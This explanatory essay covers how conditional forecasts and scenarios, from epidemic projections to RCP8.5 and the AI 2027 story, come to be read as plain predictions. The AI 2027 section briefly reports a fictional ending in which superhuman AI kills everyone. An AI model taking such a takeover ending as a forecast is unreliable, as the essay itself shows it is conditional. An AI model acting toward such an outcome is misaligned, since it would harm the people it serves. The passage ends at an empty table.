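# How Conditional and Scenario Forecasts Are Misread as Plain Predictions

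## What a conditional forecast says and what it leaves open

A conditional forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely an outcome is, if a given condition holds. "If the government does nothing, half a million people will die of this disease" is a conditional forecast. An unconditional forecast has no such condition, so whoever makes one has to consider everything that could affect the death toll, including whether the government will do nothing. Epidemiologists, climate scientists, demographers and central banks all publish conditional forecasts, often because they know much more about how a system would respond to a condition than about whether the condition will come true.

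Problems start when other people repeat the forecast without the "if". A reporter or a minister, for example, announces that half a million people will die. The forecaster never made that claim and may well think it is false. People then make plans based on it, or blame the forecaster when fewer people die.

### Projections, scenarios and predictions

The condition is the assumption behind the "if". It can be almost anything, for example that birth rates stay where they are, that a vaccine arrives by spring or, for some proposed AI advisors, that nobody reads the answer. A scenario is a coherent set of assumptions about the future. A projection is the output of a model under those assumptions, with no claim that they will hold. Analysts often choose one scenario as the baseline, the reference case for comparing the others, and it is usually the one without new policy. In the glossary of the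 IPCC (2014), the UN's panel on climate change, baseline scenarios include no climate policies beyond those already in force or planned, and the panel describes them as "counterfactual constructions" that it does not intend as predictions. The word "baseline" can still mislead, because in ordinary speech it means roughly what happens normally.

The most useful account for decision makers of how predictions differ from projections is Mike MacCracken's *Prediction versus Projection – Forecast versus Possibility* (2001), a guest editorial for the newsletter WeatherZine. MacCracken, then at the U.S. Global Change Research Program, defined a prediction as a probabilistic statement that something will happen, given what people know today. The standard example is tomorrow's weather, which depends on the current state of the atmosphere and which nothing society does overnight will change much. To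 a decision maker, a prediction therefore concerns an event "likely to occur no matter what they do". MacCracken defined a forecast as one forecaster's best prediction. A projection is an "if this, then that" statement about something that could happen and that the decision maker could normally influence.

MacCracken used the distinction to explain why many scientists' low confidence in predictions for the 21st century didn't contradict the scientific consensus on warming. A Gallup survey from around 1990 had found this low confidence, and people were still citing it against the consensus a decade later. Nobody can confidently predict the climate of 2100, because it depends on energy technology and politics, but the same scientists can agree on how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions.

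Other writers use the same words differently. In *Anticipating the Future*, a guide for health researchers, Brown and Luttinen (2025) reserve "forecast" for short-term numerical estimates. They use "prediction" for expert judgement that may include hypothetical policy changes, which MacCracken would have called projection. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making for a workshop in Washington, uses "forecast" and "projection" interchangeably. Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London, in a talk to epidemic modellers that appears in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, used "projection" when present conditions continue and "scenario" when they change, and warned that people call all of these forecasts. Readers therefore learn little from the label on a graph and have to look for the condition.

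The demographer Nathan Keyfitz argued in "On Future Population", a paper written for a 1971 symposium and published in 1972, that users care about population projections mainly to the extent that they can treat them as forecasts, and that most will do so anyway. The Norwegian statistician Jan Hoem, in *Levels of Error in Population Forecasts* (1972), disputed one of Keyfitz's main conclusions but agreed with this observation. He added that most official calculations fall somewhere between a true projection and a pure forecast, so users are partly justified in reading them as forecasts. Both men knew the field well, but these are their observations, not measurements.

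In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, Keyfitz (1984) recounts how population figures came to be called projections. P. K. Whelpton, the pioneer of the method, called his figures estimates. When the birth rate rose in the mid-1940s, which nobody had expected, the official agencies were deeply embarrassed, but demand was too strong for them to stop publishing. Somebody then thought of calling the figures projections, meaning only the results of working out stated assumptions, so that nobody could blame the agencies for the errors. Users went on using the figures exactly as before, reasoning that a census bureau would hardly publish numbers that nobody could use, or choose assumptions that it thought unreasonable. Keyfitz regarded the arrangement as a useful fiction, since it protected the agencies and still gave users the numbers they wanted.

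In *The Making of the Future*, Hsing gives the example of a projection that California will have 35 million people in 2000 if current birth, death and migration rates continue. A planner deciding on hospital beds needs to know how many people will probably be there, which the projection does not provide. According to Hsing, planners use projections anyway, partly because the standards for making them are clearer and the figures are easier to update.

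MacCracken hoped that scientists could clear up much of the confusion by using the terms precisely and continuing to explain them, but the demographers' experience suggests that precise terms alone will not be enough.

### The missing probabilities

What the planner lacks is easy to write down. Let X₁, X₂ and so on be conditions of which exactly one will hold, and let Y be some outcome. Then the law of total probability gives

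P(Y) = Σ P(Y | Xᵢ) P(Xᵢ)

The unconditional forecast, P(Y), is the probability of the outcome under each condition, multiplied by the probability of that condition and summed over all the conditions. A scenario projection supplies one P(Y | Xᵢ), the probability of the outcome if condition Xᵢ holds. Very often nobody supplies P(Xᵢ), the probability of the condition itself, and *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) describes this omission as the usual practice among modellers.

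An invented epidemic shows how much can depend on the missing term. Suppose a government will take no measures, moderate measures or strict ones, and modellers have projected the deaths in each case. The same rule applies to averages, so the expected number of deaths is the sum of the last column.

| Measures | Deaths in that case | Probability of that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 5% | 25,000 |
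| Moderate | 50,000 | 70% | 35,000 |
| Strict | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
| Expected deaths | | | 62,500 |

A headline writer would pick 500,000, the death toll in the case without measures. The expected toll is 62,500, an eighth of that. This figure is an average across the cases, none of which ends with 62,500 deaths, and the most likely toll is 50,000. A planner should not dismiss the case without measures as unrealistic, because it has a one-in-twenty chance of happening and accounts for two-fifths of the expected deaths.

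Tables like this one usually reach the public without the probability column. Readers can then conclude only that the expected toll lies between 10,000 and 500,000. Small changes in the missing probabilities matter a good deal. Moving five percentage points from "moderate" to "none" raises the expected toll to 85,000 without changing any projection.

One decent reason for forecasters to leave the column blank is that the reader may be the person who decides. A health minister choosing between moderate and strict measures needs to compare 50,000 deaths with 10,000, and doesn't need an outsider's estimate of which she will choose. But Runge and colleagues point out that one body's decision is an uncertainty for others who have to plan around it. When the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is deciding whether to recommend a vaccine, a hospital planning its staffing doesn't know what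 the agency will choose. A table with the blank column can therefore give the minister everything she needs but lack information that is important to the hospital.

A scenario is usually a single exact path, with a specific tonnage of carbon for 2030 and another for 2040. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) notes that when modellers publish several scenarios, at most one set of assumptions will come true, and probably none will exactly. According to the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, a single line through a space of possible futures has no finite probability, but a region of that space does. "Moderate measures" in the table therefore has to include everything that would count as moderate, and the categories together have to cover everything that could happen.

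When those requirements are met, projections together form a forecast. Runge and colleagues treat this as one of six purposes for which modellers can design scenarios. They classified 17 rounds of projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which brought together many modelling teams from December 2020, and found that none had this purpose. Most were designed to compare interventions or to give health agencies a sense of what might be coming. Anyone who read a curve from the hub as the expected course of the pandemic was using it for a purpose its designers had not intended.

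### Seeing a condition and bringing it about

A reader who remembers the "if" can still misread a conditional forecast, because the word is ambiguous. The forecast may be about how many people die in outbreaks where strict measures are in place, which concerns P(Y | X), or about how many would die if somebody imposed such measures, which concerns P(Y | do X) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

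A forecast based on seeing strict measures in place and a forecast based on imposing them can point in opposite directions. Another invented disease is equally likely to turn out severe or mild. Without strict measures, the severe form kills 100,000 people and the mild form 10,000. Strict measures cut deaths by 60% either way, to 40,000 and 4,000. Governments impose them in nine out of ten severe outbreaks but only one out of ten mild ones. The records will therefore show an average of 36,400 deaths in outbreaks with strict measures and 19,000 in outbreaks without them, and someone reading them might conclude that the measures kill people. Yet imposing the measures in every outbreak would give an average of 22,000 deaths, and never imposing them would give 55,000. The measures save lives, but outbreaks that have them average more deaths because governments mostly impose them when the disease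 is severe.

This also affects the sum in the table. To project deaths under strict measures, modellers normally switch the measures on in the model, which gives the "do" figure, but the law of total probability uses the figures one would observe. In the example, governments impose strict measures half the time overall, so averaging the "do" figures gives 38,500 expected deaths instead of the correct 27,700. Similarly, if the death tolls in the earlier table come from a model with the measures switched on, 62,500 is right only if the government's choice is unrelated to how dangerous the disease turns out to be.

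A good forecasting record does not show that a model can predict the effects of an intervention. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) points out that a model can predict the next few weeks well even if its structure is wrong. Its forecast for a new intervention depends on assumptions about how the intervention would change transmission, behaviour and even the reporting of cases. These assumptions often go unstated, and the data may not be enough to determine them.

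### Three misreadings

The most common complaint is that people drop the condition and hear P(Y | X) as P(Y). The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Why Understanding Climate Scenarios Matters for Investors and Policymakers* describes how "if X happens, then Y" turns into "Y will happen" once a scenario is public. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB), an American research organisation, gives an example from the UN's population projections, which have low, medium and high variants. The medium variant assumes that family planning use will grow and fertility will fall as it did elsewhere. Many readers take the fall in fertility as automatic, but it often depends on investment in family planning, health and girls' education, and many countries that invested too little did not see the assumed decline. Between the 2010 and 2012 editions, the UN raised its estimates of the 2010 population for more than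 half the countries of Africa.

Other readers remember the condition but take the scenario for the most likely one. Their mistake is in P(Xᵢ), a probability the forecaster did not give them. Commentators did this when they presented RCP8.5, a climate scenario with very high emissions, as business as usual. This reading is not always wrong. The demographers Lutz and Goldstein remark that people typically consider medium population variants the most likely forecasts, and that these have generally been impressively accurate. Keyfitz noticed that by 1982 the UN itself was describing its medium variant in terms of trends that seemed more likely to occur, so it seems unfair to blame readers for believing that.

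The remaining misreading is to treat a forecast as a promise, which can happen only when the forecaster has some control over the outcome. Nobody would take an epidemiologist's forecast of 500,000 deaths as a promise, but a central bank sets the interest rates it forecasts. Suppose a central bank says that it expects to keep rates near zero for two years if inflation stays low, and a couple takes out a variable-rate mortgage because of that. When inflation rises and the bank raises rates, the couple feels that the bank has broken its word, even though the forecast applied only if inflation stayed low.

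One can usually tell these readers apart by asking what they would expect if the condition failed. Someone who has dropped the condition would expect the same outcome, which in an epidemic can look like fatalism. Someone who has mistaken the scenario for the likely one would expect a different outcome, but doubts that the condition will fail. The couple with the mortgage think the bank should keep rates low even if the condition failed.

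Misreading a conditional forecast is a different error from misjudging probability. People do misjudge probability in some ways. In the laboratory studies that the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making reviews, people gave ranges that should have contained the true answer half the time but typically contained it only 20 to 40% of the time. They were too sure of their estimates, whereas people who misread a conditional forecast are mistaken about what is being forecast. A forecast without probabilities, such as "if nobody acts, exactly 500,000 people will die", is as easy to misread in this way as one that gives a percentage. The center's staff believe, but have not established, that most people cope tolerably with rain forecasts, betting odds and the cone on a hurricane map. If they are right, many of the people who misread scenarios have no great trouble with uncertainty itself.

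Adding error bars therefore does not solve the problem either. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, use early COVID-19 in Michigan to show how a health department might project an outbreak before it arrives. Six weeks after the first infection, they project 4,100 reported cases a day, with a 95% interval from 1,500 to 15,100. This wide interval reflects uncertainty about things like how fast cases double and how many of them get reported, but in every one of the 10,000 runs behind it, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially. If the state had closed schools and offices in the second week and held cases to 300 a day, the result would have fallen far below the interval, but the interval could still have been sound.

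## Why readers take a described future for a likely one

When a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, people mostly understand the probability but often misunderstand what event it refers to. For *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980), Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. On two questions about what the numbers meant, 65% and 90% answered correctly. But only 39% knew that the forecast referred to rain at a particular point in the area, while 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. Leaving out the number didn't help, as only 28% identified the event correctly when the forecast said "precipitation is likely today".

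Reading "500,000 deaths if nobody acts" as "500,000 deaths" is the same kind of mistake as reading a forecast of rain at the airport as a forecast of rain somewhere in the county. Murphy and colleagues pointed out that official forecasts seldom explained which kind of rain they meant, so the public's ignorance was hardly surprising. Likewise, people who read a headline without the "if" have made no mental error, because nobody told them about the condition. Psychology is needed to explain why other readers see the condition and still take the forecast as unconditional.

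Some readers may guess a missing probability from the forecaster's tone. Baruch Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses a 2005 survey on bird flu in which technology experts tended to think efficient human transmission more probable than public health experts did. Fischhoff considers the technology experts as smart a lay audience as one could imagine, but he suspects that they noticed the health experts' great concern and assumed the probability must be high. But if a disease is expected to kill 15% of patients, a 10% chance that it will start spreading efficiently is plenty of reason for concern. The press coverage didn't give the probability, so readers had little besides the experts' concern to go on.

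### Supposing that something is true

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

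Earlier researchers found similar effects when people explained a hypothetical event, and thought the explaining caused them. Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and the explaining made no difference. He concluded that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

Derek Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), gives a different explanation that fits conditional forecasts better. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they look for and interpret information in ways that favor it over the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

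To follow a conditional forecast such as "if nobody acts, half a million people will die", a reader has to suppose for a moment that nobody acts. If Koehler is right, supposing this could make inaction seem more likely, even to a reader who remembers the "if". This is an inference, because Carroll's students imagined an election result, not a condition on which another result depended.

Thinking about how an event could happen also may not always make it seem more likely. In one of the eight experiments that Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), 481 UK residents read forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility", and chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. With "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, but with "a small possibility", 80%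 chose a reason why it would. Yet on average they took "a small possibility" to mean about 19% and "unlikely" to mean about 24%. Turning people's attention towards the flood did not raise their estimate of its probability, perhaps because the phrase itself states that the probability is small, which a scenario usually doesn't do.

### Adding a cause

Published scenarios usually describe how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. This can make them more convincing, although every added detail is another thing that could turn out wrong. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a test of this on 245 students at the University of British Columbia and 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the Istanbul participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some people estimated the probability that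 an outcome would occur in 1983, and others the probability that it would occur together with a possible cause.

| Outcome | Cause added | Who judged | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

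The figures are geometric means, and in each row the longer story is rated more probable than its ending alone. It can't be, because whenever the Soviet Union invades Poland and the superpowers suspend relations, the superpowers suspend relations. Tversky and Kahneman called this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Their explanation is close to what happens when a condition loses its force. The probability of a cause X and an effect Y together is

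P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it more natural to judge P(Y | X), the probability of the effect given the cause, than the probability that both happen. This higher number then serves as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an invasion has a 1% chance of happening, and that a diplomatic break has a 30% chance if it does. The probability of both is 0.3%. A forecaster who starts from 30% and works downwards will probably stop too early, giving too little weight to the small chance of an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman did not ask the forecasters for P(Y | X), so this explanation is their interpretation.

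Nobody in these tests saw both versions, so the analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered, and each group may have answered sensibly given what it had in mind. But Tversky and Kahneman also let 115 students compare two statements directly. They asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the longer statement instead said that one man had had a heart attack and a different man was over 55, only 29% of another 90 people made the mistake. The students seem to have been responding to the link between age and heart attacks.

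Attempts to reproduce the conjunction fallacy have had mixed results. The best-known example is Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student whom people judge more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a later version of the test with 1,032 people. On average, participants thought that 10 out of 100 people like Linda would be bank tellers, but 19 would be both bank tellers and feminists. The effect did not appear for James, the rebellious son of artists. Participants expected 18 out of 100 people like him to be Republicans and 15 to be both Republicans and artists.

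The experiments in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* also used Linda. Mild financial incentives made errors significantly less common than Tversky and Kahneman had found, and errors fell sharply when people could consult each other, especially in groups of three. A minister who discusses a scenario with her advisers may be less likely to make the error than someone who reads it alone. But Linda and James are personality sketches, so neither set of experiments shows whether the Istanbul result would be repeated today.

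### Hearing "if" as "only if"

People also read more into the word "if" than it means. The standard example is "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Most children would conclude that they will get nothing if they don't mow the lawn, although the sentence doesn't strictly imply this. Von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, credits the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky with first describing this inference in 1971, under the name "conditional perfection".

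Researchers still disagree about how often people make the inference. Farr (2011), in *Focus Influences the Presence of Conditional Perfection*, found that people made it significantly more often when the conversation emphasized the condition, and only infrequently otherwise. In one scenario, a character could earn 2.50 euros by selling either an eel or a pike. People were less satisfied with the answer "If you sell an eel, you get 2.50 euros" when the question was "When do I get 2.50 euros?" than when it was "What happens if I sell an eel?" Fabrizio Cariani and Lance Rips objected that the answer could have seemed merely incomplete, since it left out the pike. In seven experiments published in 2023, they found that the question made no difference. Evcen and Barner, however, report in a poster, *Conditional inferences are derived without delay*, that people make the inference regularly, even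 when they are mentally occupied with something else.

Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, tried to settle the matter with videos of a woman called Mary, who had three coloured buttons and heard an animal sound through headphones when she pressed one. She answered every question about the buttons by saying that the blue one would play a dog barking. Participants were more likely to conclude that only the blue button did so when she had been asked which button would play a bark than when she had been asked what the blue button would do. Mary's knowledge also affected how often they made this inference, which was about 72% of the time when she had tried all three buttons and 21% when she had tried only two.

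Suppose an epidemiologist says that hospitals will run out of beds if the government does nothing. A listener who takes "if" to mean "only if" will conclude that hospitals will have enough beds if the government does something. The epidemiologist may not believe this, since weak measures might only delay the shortage. If Mary's buttons are any guide, listeners are more likely to make this mistake when the epidemiologist seems to know the whole subject, because they will expect her to mention any other way the beds could run out.

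Reading "if" as "only if" helps explain why people feel misled when a government acts and the hospitals fill up anyway. It does not explain why people turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, because someone who reads "only if" has noticed the condition and given it too much weight.

### Do readers keep the condition?

Few studies seem to have tested directly whether people remember the condition attached to a forecast. Such a test would give people a conditional forecast and later ask how likely they think the condition is, how likely the outcome is, and what they would expect if the condition failed. Neither Carroll nor Tversky and Kahneman did this. Their results make it plausible that describing a future gives it unwarranted credibility, but they don't show how often readers of real projections forget the condition.

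An experiment at the 2015 climate conference in Paris comes closer, and its results look rather different. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators. They first asked how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or more than 4°C by 2100, given countries' emission pledges. The pledges ran only to 2030, so the policymakers had to use their own expectations about later emissions. The interviewers then presented a pathway in which emissions stay roughly constant for the rest of the century, along with the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. They told the policymakers to take this pathway as given and asked for the probabilities again.

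About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them, and 18% did not change their answers. On the whole, the policymakers' new probabilities stayed closer to their earlier beliefs than to the models' forecasts. European business students who had prepared for a simulated climate negotiation began with similar beliefs but moved further. The policymakers moved more when the graph showed every model's result, but this made no difference to the students.

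These people were clearly not simply accepting a projection. This could mean that experienced readers pay too little attention to forecasts, the opposite of the danger in the laboratory studies. Bosetti and colleagues are cautious about that conclusion, because someone who knows the controversies over climate models could reasonably keep their own view. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to give numbers that conflicted with their country's position.

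But the policymakers may also have ignored the condition. The interviewers asked for P(Y | X), the probability of each level of warming on one emission pathway, and got answers close to P(Y), the policymakers' unconditional forecast. A delegate might think warming will probably stay below 2°C because she expects emissions to fall steeply after 2030. If she takes constant emissions as given, she no longer has that reason, and the probability she gives to staying below 2°C should drop. If it hardly drops, she may distrust the models, or she may still be relying on her own expectations about emissions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

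A described future may be most persuasive to people who have no firm view of their own. The policymakers reported more confidence in their initial estimates than the students did, and among people who weren't negotiators, the more confident ended up further from the models. But confidence made no difference among the negotiators, who stayed furthest from the models, so it can't be the whole explanation.

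### The case of *AI 2027*

The essay *Burdensome Details* applies the result from Istanbul to futurists, suggesting that people might believe their long, detailed histories of the future because the details make them plausible. But a story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, is a history of this kind. It tells, in places month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research and develops superhuman systems in 2027. In one ending the company races on and AI kills everyone, and in the other it slows down and people keep control.

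AI 2027 was described by its authors as their best guess, so it was more than a projection. But they didn't expect all of it to happen. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive, but gave it less than an even chance of arriving by the end of that year. The dates by which they gave it an even chance were somewhat later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. In November 2025 they added a note to the website clarifying this.

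The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose somebody gives AI of this kind a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 49% covering the chance that it never arrives and a thin spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that such AI won't have arrived by the end of that year, and the median is 2030.

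Journalists often missed this. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and contrasted 2027 with the later dates in the group's new forecast. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by less than this comparison suggests, because it starts from the most likely year instead of his median. The headline also presented human extinction as a scheduled event, although it happens in only one of the two endings. The group published a clarification later that month.

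The misreading of *AI 2027* is partly due to the choice of title, not only to careless journalists, because a year is much easier to repeat than a probability distribution. The Reserve Bank of Australia had a similar problem when a date overshadowed the conditions in its interest-rate guidance. *AI 2027* did forecast roughly when and how quickly AI would advance, but its endings were conditional on a decision that nobody had yet made, and many of its details were there to make the story concrete. Readers were right to take 2027 as the forecast's most likely year, but wrong to think it predicted the end of the world for that year.

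## Climate scenarios and the worst case read as the expected future

RCP8.5 is probably the most disputed scenario in climate science. Energy modellers published it in 2011 as one of four "representative concentration pathways", which gave climate modellers a common set of inputs. The 8.5 measures how far human activity would upset the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre, though some people assume it is a temperature. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that this pathway would warm the world to 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

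### How RCP8.5 became business as usual

McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck*, an article for the website Carbon Brief, that RCP8.5 was meant to reflect roughly the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios available at the time, which assumed no climate policy. RCP8.5 therefore had two conditions, that governments adopt no climate policy and that emissions turn out higher than in about nine-tenths of the published no-policy scenarios.

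Suppose there was a 40% chance in 2011 that governments would do nothing to limit emissions. RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of scenarios that assumed this. If that percentile were a probability, the chance of emissions at least as high as in RCP8.5 would have been about 10% of 40%, or 4%. The percentile isn't really a probability, because modellers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they think them. But the calculation shows how much people leave out when they call RCP8.5 "business as usual". They usually keep the assumption that governments do nothing, but omit that RCP8.5's emissions are high even among scenarios with that assumption.

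The business-as-usual label was more reasonable in 2011 than it looks now. Global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and clean alternatives were still expensive in most countries. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who described the pathway that year, called it a business-as-usual case themselves, although one with high population, low incomes and high energy demand.

The second condition became harder to see each time one group of researchers passed the scenario to another. Energy modellers knew the whole range of baselines and where RCP8.5 stood in it. Climate modellers received only four pathways, and RCP8.5 was the only one designed as a world without climate policy. They had good reasons to run it, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Researchers studying crops, floods or heat deaths then used the climate models' output. Many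 wanted to compare a world with climate policy to one without, and RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for the world without.

Some papers described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which suggested that it was the likely result of not acting. Detlef van Vuuren, who has helped develop these scenarios for many years, told McSweeney and colleagues that this was incorrect and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". A journalist covering such a paper would have had to go back two or three steps in the literature to learn this. To a newspaper reader, "business as usual" sounds like what will happen if everyone carries on as now, including with existing climate policies, so the reader also misses the scenario's assumption that there are no such policies.

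### What scientists and journalists call a projection

Climate scientists don't all use "projection" and "prediction" the same way. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed them in 2008 and found that about 29% associated projections with probable developments, while about 20% associated predictions with merely possible ones. Both answers conflict with the IPCC's usage. When climate scientists answered the same questions in 2013, the figures were 28% and 16% (Bray 2013, *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*).

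In 2013, about 35% of scientists with up to five years' experience thought a simulation based on a scenario yields a prediction, compared with 15% of those with more than fifteen years. This could mean scientists learn the distinction on the job, or only that they learn the IPCC's vocabulary.

The survey probably overstates the confusion. Roger Pielke Sr., a climatologist, argued in the comments under Bray's post that a projection is a prediction with a "what if" attached. Von Storch replied that projections describe possible outcomes and predictions describe probable ones. Both can be right, because a projection can describe the probable outcome of a condition that is only possible. A scientist who understood projections this way could have associated them with probable developments without being confused.

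The best evidence about journalists comes from Painter, Marshall and Leitzell (2024), in *Communicating climate futures*. They examined 252 online articles about the three main parts of the IPCC's sixth assessment, which came out in 2021 and 2022. These came from popular news sites in Britain, the United States and India, from English-language media across Africa, and from Reuters.

| | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
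|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 103 | 67 | 82 |
| Used the word "scenario" | 48.5% | 22% | 22% |
| Conveyed that there was a range of scenarios | 55% | 38% | 19.5% |
| Used "prediction" or "forecast" for scenarios | 24% | 18% | 2% |

Only 18 of the 252 articles, or 7%, explained even briefly how the scenarios were calculated. The word "scenarios" appeared 115 times in the IPCC's summary for policymakers of the physical science report, but never in the main text of the press release. It was also missing from the release for the impacts report, and appeared once in the third release. Journalists tend to follow these releases closely, so many would have had to find the conditions for themselves.

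Painter and colleagues speculate that "prediction" and "forecast" were rare in coverage of the third report because its summary stated that its scenarios were neither. If they are right, that is encouraging, because such a sentence is easy to add. But fewer than a fifth of those articles conveyed that there was a range of scenarios, so their writers also had fewer occasions to call one a prediction.

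Counting words also doesn't show whether readers were misled. Painter and colleagues cite a *Guardian* article that reported that "under the high and very high emissions scenarios" global heating "is predicted to reach 3.6C and 4.4C". "Predicted" is the wrong verb by the IPCC's standards, but the article states the condition. An article that avoided the word "predict" but said the world faces 4.4°C, without mentioning the scenario, would have been much worse.

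In another example, Sky News reported that the IPCC "predicts" that warming will continue for several years even in the best case. The verb is defensible here, because an outcome that is very likely under every scenario is very likely without any condition, provided the scenarios cover everything that could plausibly happen. Scientists can therefore make unconditional forecasts for the next decade or so, when the scenarios more or less agree, but not for 2100, when they don't.

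Some of the coverage had improved. In 2018 the IPCC had said that emissions would have to fall 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. Many news stories turned this into a deadline of twelve years to prevent catastrophe and dropped the target that the date depended on. Painter and colleagues found such a deadline in only 6% of their articles, not counting those that mentioned one to reject it. All three researchers had worked for the IPCC, but their findings are not especially favorable to its press office.

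### For and against RCP8.5

By 2020 researchers were openly disputing the label. In a commentary in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. RCP8.5 assumes that coal use will grow about fivefold by 2100, an increase that two other researchers had called exceptionally unlikely in 2017. Emissions roughly followed the pathway until the early 2010s, then grew more slowly. Over the past decade, according to McSweeney and colleagues, they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

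Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, and Justin Ritchie were harsher, arguing in *Distorting the view of our climate future* (2021) that climate researchers and the IPCC had misused scenarios for more than a decade. They complained, among other things, that researchers compared pathways that differed in much more than climate policy. RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 came from different modelling teams, which made different assumptions about population and economic growth. Subtracting the damage in one from the damage in the other therefore doesn't give the benefit of climate policy. Measuring that benefit requires scenarios that differ only in policy.

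Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario, and argued that it was also the best match up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Cumulative emissions are a sensible check because they largely determine how much the world warms, but the totals for two paths can stay close for years after their annual emissions diverge.

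Suppose a scenario starts at 40 billion tonnes in 2005 and rises by a billion tonnes every year, while actual emissions match it until 2012 and then stay flat. By 2020, annual emissions are 15% below the scenario, but the total since 2005 is less than 5% below it. A close match in the total is therefore weak evidence about where emissions are going. Hausfather and Peters also objected that the match up to mid-century depended on assuming large emissions from land use.

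A better defence of RCP8.5 is that it can be useful to study even if it is unlikely. Some risks appear only at high levels of warming, so studies of moderate scenarios would miss them. The climate could also respond more strongly than expected, for example if warming soils release more carbon dioxide and methane. Lower emissions could then cause the warming in RCP8.5, although the scenario's fivefold increase in coal use would be no more realistic.

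Asking what a study is for resolves much of the dispute. An engineer testing whether a flood barrier would survive an extreme case can reasonably use RCP8.5. An economist estimating the expected cost of doing nothing can't use it alone, because that estimate requires an average over the possible outcomes without policy, and RCP8.5 is near the top of that range. The critics were right about the label, which is a good reason to relabel many studies but not to ignore them. A finding about crops at 3°C of warming is still informative even if the world reaches 3°C later than the study assumed, or never does.

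### The new scenarios

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published their plan for the scenarios that the next generation of climate models will use, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also concluded that many of the older pathways with the lowest emissions no longer matched what had happened since 2020.

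The final emissions data came out on 1 September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the data through a simple climate model to estimate the warming. The full climate models may give somewhat different results.

| Scenario | Condition | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
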